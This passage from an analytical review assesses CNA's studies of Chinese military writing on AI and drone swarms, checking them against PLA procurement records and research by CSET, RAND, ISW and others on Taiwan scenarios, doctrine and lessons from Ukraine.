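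The lessons about cheap drones and jamming are better supported than the case for swarms, which is mostly extrapolation. Ditter lists among the lessons of recent conflicts that swarms are superior to single drones, but the two fullest arguments for this date from September 2019 and December 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the later one, Senior Colonel Wu Minwen argued that a swarm can lose hundreds of drones and keep fighting, mix drone types to suit the mission, and process more information than a human operator. Wu also warned that an enemy might decipher the swarm's algorithms.

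Ditter writes that "recent writings" apply the lessons of Ukraine to the use of swarms against Taiwan, but cites only one article, from the Dalian Naval Academy. CNA reports three missions from the article, early warning, reconnaissance and electronic warfare, each of which a single drone could do. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how such lessons reach PLA training and procurement.

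### The evidence on Taiwan

The oldest of the main sources on a landing is a 2020 article by Hu Hang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's leading school for science and engineering. They divided an island landing into the crossing, the landing itself and the operations that follow, and gave swarms ten roles, including scouting, delivering supplies, deceiving the enemy and supporting troops. The list covers nearly everything a drone might do and does not rank the roles by importance, so it looks more like brainstorming than a military requirement. Hu and colleagues wrote that Chinese swarm research was still "in the theoretical research stage". Their article is good evidence that researchers at an important PLA school were interested in the idea, but not that any commander had adopted it.

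The launcher tests, at least, involved real drones. In September 2020 a CETC subsidiary tested a truck-mounted launcher with 48 tubes and released drones from helicopters. Ditter relies on a report from a Chinese university. In CNA's translation of the report's title, the truck launches 48 "cruise missiles". The Chinese term presumably means loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The War Zone counted at most 11 drones flying in formation in the company's video, with a person directing them from a tablet, and said it was unclear whether the PLA had the system in service. Tate (2020), writing for the defense publisher Janes, noted that CETC had released the footage and that the location was undisclosed, but expected the PLA to deploy swarms soon.

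In May 2021 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that CETC had tested a launcher that can hold up to 200 drones. CNA does not report how many flew. Wang Mingliang, an air force professor, told CCTV that the test was an important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not have one yet. CNA does not connect either test with Taiwan.

In September 2026, CETC's research institute warned that a mass flight can look impressive without being effective in combat, according to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The institute described China as still moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use, although in March CCTV had shown a complete swarm system called Atlas, with launch, command and support vehicles.

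The July 2021 exercise is the strongest evidence because it involved a combat unit practicing a landing. CCTV showed an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army, headquartered across the strait from Taiwan, using small rotary-wing drones to scout an island before troops attacked. CCTV called this the first use of swarms as the "vanguard of attack" in a large island-seizure operation. But state television shows what the state wants people to see, and the intended audience probably included Taiwan. CCTV did not say how many drones took part, and footage of drones in formation cannot show whether they were coordinating with one another or following preset routes.

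Two years later, *Weapon* reported that some of the drones in the exercise had jammed the enemy and others had carried out suicide attacks. CNA's summary of the broadcast mentions neither, and the magazine article has "Unstoppable" in its title, so the article's claims warrant some caution. Ditter also writes that the PLA's amphibious forces "began conducting exercises with drone swarms in 2021" but cites only this exercise. It could have been the start of regular training or a single demonstration for the broadcast.

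In the 2024 simulation, Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, and colleagues modeled an attempt to blockade an unnamed island, shaped roughly like Taiwan, with only uncrewed systems. They found that more drones, or better ones, "did not necessarily yield better results". Once the force was large and varied enough, it could control the island and the surrounding waters and keep outside help away.

This finding complicates the case for cheap mass, because it suggests that larger numbers stop helping after a certain point. But the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. For example, Chen and colleagues treated their largest reconnaissance drones as out of reach of most air defense missiles, and a defender who could shoot them down might get a very different result. CNA doesn't report how many runs they made, where the threshold lay, or how they modeled the outside help, which in a real blockade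 might be the US Navy. The article is much stronger evidence that PLA engineers are studying an uncrewed blockade than that one would work.

In the body of the study, Ditter writes that PLA research on swarms for Taiwan "may be moving past the theoretical phase", which is a fair reading of these items. The executive summary omits the "may" and presents Taiwan as the purpose of the research. The description of *Unmanned Invasion* (2025), CNA's podcast about the study, is just as firm. It is harder to prove that the research is meant for Taiwan than that the PLA is interested in using swarms there, and some of the Chinese writers give a different reason for the research. Huang Xiaoyang and colleagues, for example, called in 2021 for faster work on swarms because of the "realistic threat" from American progress. The PLA could also use a truckload of drones on the border with India.

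### Defenses and borrowed American research

Chinese researchers are also working on how to stop swarms. They divide the task into detecting the drones, disabling them (for example by jamming), destroying them with weapons such as guns or lasers, and hiding or disguising the target. Ditter writes that the Chinese navy is "experimentally testing" countermeasures, but the example given is a computer model of shipborne lasers. There is better evidence from January 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV showed a navy unit training against simulated attacks by multiple drones (Asia Society, *PLA Watch 14*, 2026).

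Ditter reports that Chinese writers think China is catching up with the United States in swarm technology or even surpassing it. The most confident statements come from a drone-industry website, which wrote in 2021 that only China and the United States could control hundreds or thousands of drones in a swarm, and from *Weapon*, which called China's progress "quite encouraging" in 2023. Neither source is neutral, and CNA reports no direct comparison of the two countries' swarms.

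Much of what the Chinese authors know about swarms comes from the United States. Wu's examples included a disposable US Navy drone called Cicada and algorithms from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In 2022 Guo Cui and colleagues cited simulations from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer and an average of 2.8 got through. The original source appears to be *UAV swarm attack* (2012), a report in which Pham, Dickerson and colleagues looked for ways to improve destroyers' defenses. A summary on Military.com, *U.S. Navy Plans to Fly First Drone Swarm This Summer* (2016), says five to ten drones attacked, which is consistent with the Chinese figure of eight.

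Some retellings also made the result more dramatic. In 2019 *People's Daily* wrote that American simulations had shown the destroyers' Aegis defense system to be "unable to deal with drone swarm attacks". If the newspaper was referring to the same research, the simulated ship had stopped about two-thirds of the drones with the defenses of 2012.

Some of the analysis CNA reads in Chinese articles like these is originally American. The articles help show which American publications the PLA follows, and Ditter warns US forces that Chinese researchers search those publications for weaknesses. But when Chinese experts agree with American ones that destroyers are vulnerable to swarms, this is not necessarily independent confirmation, because both may be relying on the same 2012 model.

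## How the findings compare with contract records and other research

Purchasing records are a useful check on the writings CNA reads. An officer who predicts in *PLA Daily* that software will soon run battles loses nothing if he is wrong, but a unit has to spend money to have a company write that software. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, has collected thousands of these records from the PLA's public tenders.

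### What the PLA tries to buy

In 2021, the year of CNA's survey, CSET examined the PLA's AI purchases in *Harnessed Lightning*. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) summarizes CSET's earlier research, which found that the PLA was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Some of these uses are much more mundane than those discussed in the essays in CNA's survey. Predictive maintenance, for example, means estimating when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it first.

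*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 PLA notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The state-owned companies with the most contracts were CETC, CASC and NORINCO. All three appear in CNA's work, CETC and CASC for their drones and NORINCO for its journals.

Newer companies also win multiple contracts. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Someone who read only defense-industry journals would probably miss these companies.

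The contracts are small relative to China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The full set of notices includes 1,039 that the PLA published from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024. That is a 20 percent rise, although McFaul and colleagues report 16 percent.

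Award notices are better for identifying sellers than for working out what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) investigates what the PLA wants by using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. In these documents, the PLA describes a product and invites bids. The study concentrates on command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

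The PLA's contract requests match several themes in CNA's survey. Chinese writers covered in the survey called data the "new oil", and the PLA has asked for software that would collect news, social media and business data to predict social unrest or political tension. It has also asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes, which are among the more plausible forms of what Chinese writers call cognitive warfare.

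Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed AI as a remedy for the poor judgment of some PLA officers. But according to the purchasing research by Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. That argument would probably be awkward to make in the PLA's own newspaper, which may explain why Pollpeter and Kerrigan didn't find it.

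In one request relevant to drone swarms, the PLA sought a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. That is far enough to cross the Taiwan Strait, but it would suit many other missions too. The aircraft may not form a swarm in the strict sense, since one headquarters could direct each of them separately. Still, the request is better evidence than an essay would be that somebody in the PLA wants to control drones on this scale.

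Contract records can provide a buyer, a date and a specification, which an essay can't. But a request does not show that anyone delivered the product, and even an award does not show that it worked or that troops use it. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

Public tenders also exclude classified purchases, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests. The PLA publishes many of these tenders to attract companies it has not worked with before, so they probably overstate the role of newcomers. A company that does well in public bidding may then get contracts by invitation, which outsiders never see. The study also leaves out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover later, so it is a poor guide to how many drones the PLA is buying.

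These records are harder for outsiders to check than the articles CNA cites. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive. CNA's notes contain mistakes, but they usually give a reader enough information to find the original article.

### Other readings of Chinese experts

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), by a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, is the closest parallel to CNA's survey. It reviews more than 370 articles from *PLA Daily*, about ten times as many as CNA took from that newspaper. Like CNA's sources, these articles say AI will bring large advantages in decision-making, unmanned weapons and cognitive operations, but acknowledge that it can malfunction, learn from biased data or be deceived by an enemy. CNA's small sample therefore seems to have represented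 the newspaper fairly well. Even a larger sample wouldn't show whether the newspaper represents the PLA's plans.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, draws on a wider range of writings, up to mid-2025. They conclude that the PLA wants AI mainly to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The PLA hopes to connect those steps better, share information between domains such as sea and space, and get multiple AI agents to work together. This is close to the faster OODA loop in CNA's material. They also found that official PLA media often discuss AI in logistics, which fits the maintenance software in CSET's earlier research.

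Wang and colleagues write that many PLA decision-makers are "starting to recognize" the difficulties of using AI and the weaknesses it could create. Luo Fengqi had already recognized such problems in a press article in early 2020. It is also hard to tell from articles what decision-makers recognize.

The misgivings are strongest in Bresnick's study, which draws on specialist journals. Chinese experts writing in those journals doubted that the PLA could protect its networks, keep communications working in a major war, gather good enough data or test AI properly. They feared that untrustworthy AI might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly troops. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found no discussion of how a first strike with AI might escalate, but that may reflect what newspapers cover more than what Chinese experts in general discuss.

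Many of the experts Bresnick read also thought that the PLA was behind the US military in AI, while Ditter reports Chinese confidence about swarms. China could be ahead in swarms and behind in other areas, but Bresnick's choice of articles also affects the comparison. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles, which makes the experts look more worried. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. That is reasonable, though an engineer may recommend better sensors to get funding for them.

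| Source | Data | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 press articles, 2017–2020 | No settled official understanding of intelligent warfare | Mostly one newspaper |
| Takagi | More than 370 *PLA Daily* articles | High hopes, with acknowledged risks | Only one newspaper |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 2020–2022 | Doubts about trustworthy AI, data and testing | Focus on articles about obstacles |
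| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 publications, plus officers' statements | AI mainly as a way to improve kill chains | Published views only |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 contract awards, 2023–2024 | State firms lead, but many newcomers win | No classified contracts |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for proposals, 2023–2024 | Broad experiments with AI for command and intelligence | No proof of delivery or use |

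### Did a textbook settle the matter?

CNA found that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, argues in a short paper, *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), that it had. According to Mayer, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, made intelligent warfare the dominant model of future conflict and marked "a decisive doctrinal turn".

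CNA's survey could not have found this because its sample included only press articles, although the textbook came out in August 2020, within the survey's dates.

The textbook deserves more weight than a newspaper essay. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the American National Defense University, compared it with the 2017 edition. The Chinese university trains commanders from senior colonel upward, and Wuthnow thinks the textbook's authors probably had access to secret material, including China's formal military strategy. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, which introduces an English translation, calls the book a "capstone document" on that strategy.

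But Wuthnow's account of the contents supports a weaker claim than Mayer's. Wuthnow writes that such books are not "doctrine" and that the new edition does not fundamentally rethink strategy. Its postscript says that war is shifting from the informatized form to the intelligent one, but a new section in the chapter on war planning still covers "informationized local wars" and says only that their "intelligentized features" are becoming more apparent. Most of the chapters on the services now call for intelligent capabilities. The call for "intelligentized equipment" in a navy chapter does not specify whether the captain or the software decides to fire.

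The PLA's texts on fighting were more out of date. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest edition of *The Science of Campaigns*, which covers the level of war below strategy, was from 2006.

Mayer's own evidence is thin. The paper cites the textbook without page numbers, so readers cannot easily find the passages it relies on. Its reference list credits an "author's translation" but links to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's machine translation. Mayer cites an article about China's nuclear program to support the claim that AI could let senior leaders monitor operations in detail.

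After the textbook came out, other researchers reached the same conclusion as CNA. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan". Their article appeared two weeks before CNA's survey, so they could not have relied on it. In 2024 Bresnick still found no official guidance on the concept and called the definitions "purposefully vague". Some later research on Chinese defense AI relies on the CNA survey for its claim that there is no consensus on the concept, so it adds no separate evidence.

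The PLA has settled on a broad purpose for AI. Probasco and colleagues call multi-domain precision warfare the PLA's "core operational concept". Under this concept, AI helps find and strike the weak points in an enemy's military systems. The concept doesn't specify how much decision-making officers should hand over to AI.

Mayer is right that the idea had official backing, since Xi and the textbook had both endorsed AI as the direction in which war was moving by the end of 2020. But CNA's conclusion holds up, because no public source shows that the PLA had also resolved the questions that divided the Chinese writers CNA studied, above all how much command should be left to machines.

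### Is the PLA learning the right lessons from Ukraine?

Ditter reports that the PLA is learning from both sides in Ukraine and applying the lessons to Taiwan. The Institute for the Study of War, a research organization in Washington, argues in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (April 6, 2026) that the PLA is learning selectively. It may be preparing for a kind of drone war that is technologically advanced but a poor match for the attrition seen in Ukraine.

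There, the most important drones at the front are small and cheap. A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone through its onboard camera and often crashes it into a vehicle or a group of soldiers. Each side keeps redesigning its drones to get around the other's jamming, so no technical advantage lasts long. Both armies have experimented with swarms, but neither uses them widely.

Much of ISW's evidence is about what Chinese writers leave out. On March 12, 2026, *PLA Daily* ran several commentaries on foreign drone forces. One praised Rubikon, a Russian drone organization, for connecting frontline units with weapons development, but did not discuss the cheap drones that Rubikon uses. Another cited multi-million-dollar American drones to argue that unmanned warfare does not necessarily make war less expensive. A March 25 article used examples from Ukraine and the Middle East to argue that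 AI-driven swarms would come next, because AI would help drones overcome jamming. This last argument is reasonable, since jamming does limit drones in Ukraine and a drone that needs no pilot is one plausible answer.

ISW offers two explanations for the selective reading. The first is that the PLA had invested in swarms and large drones long before 2022. ISW cites a China Aerospace Studies Institute study that found a PLA-affiliated patent application for swarm technology from 2009. The second is political. Xi has expelled more than 100 senior officials since 2022, and ISW thinks officers now take a serious risk if they depart from an approved policy. That is plausible, but ISW gives no example of an officer who kept quiet about cheap drones for this reason.

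Much of the hardware also points toward swarms and sophisticated machines. The Atlas system can launch 48 drones from one vehicle and coordinate 96 from a command system. The navy's new assault ship *Sichuan* has an electromagnetic catapult, and photographs show it with what was probably a large stealth drone. According to Reuters, China has also converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones. ISW counts these as evidence too, but an old jet that flies once into its target looks more like the cheap, expendable weapon that ISW says the PLA undervalues.

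CNA's sources do contain the argument for cheap drones. Ditter lists lower production costs and easier operator training among the advantages of drones, and Tao Liang was already arguing for large numbers of cheap drones in 2018. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, experts at the PLA's Army Engineering University noted Russia's use of small and medium drones for reconnaissance early in the war. ISW accepts that the PLA will very likely field some cheap drones, and says its report is not a comprehensive review of Chinese writings. Like Ditter's study, the report gives no rule for choosing articles, so it cannot show how common the omissions are.

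The two organizations' findings are mostly compatible. CNA reports that the PLA is drawing lessons, while ISW judges whether those lessons are the right ones. CNA's evidence also supports ISW's case, because the fullest arguments for swarms in the drone study date from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

ISW cites the drone study twice to show how long the PLA has been interested in swarms. It may have stated one of the claims more firmly than the study did. ISW writes that "the PLA" identified swarms in 2021 as an area where it could surpass the United States, but Ditter's most confident source on the subject from that year was a drone-industry website. ISW gives no page number, so it may have been citing another passage.

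A military poorly prepared for a war like Ukraine's could still be prepared for an attack on Taiwan. FPV pilots in Ukraine usually work close to the front, while the PLA would first have to cross about 100 miles of water. ISW expects the PLA to use swarms to wear down air defenses on Taiwan or at American bases so that its missiles can get through. Longer-range drones would suit that job better than small FPV drones, which would matter more once troops were ashore. ISW concedes that the PLA's approach may eventually prove better.

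ISW also says it would change its assessment if it saw many more FPV drones in PLA publications and exercises, large-scale training of pilots, and new FPV companies inside existing brigades. Six months later, Lee and Bondar found that lessons from Ukraine had influenced the PLA's force structure, training and equipment. If those changes include FPV units on a large scale, ISW's criticism is already out of date.
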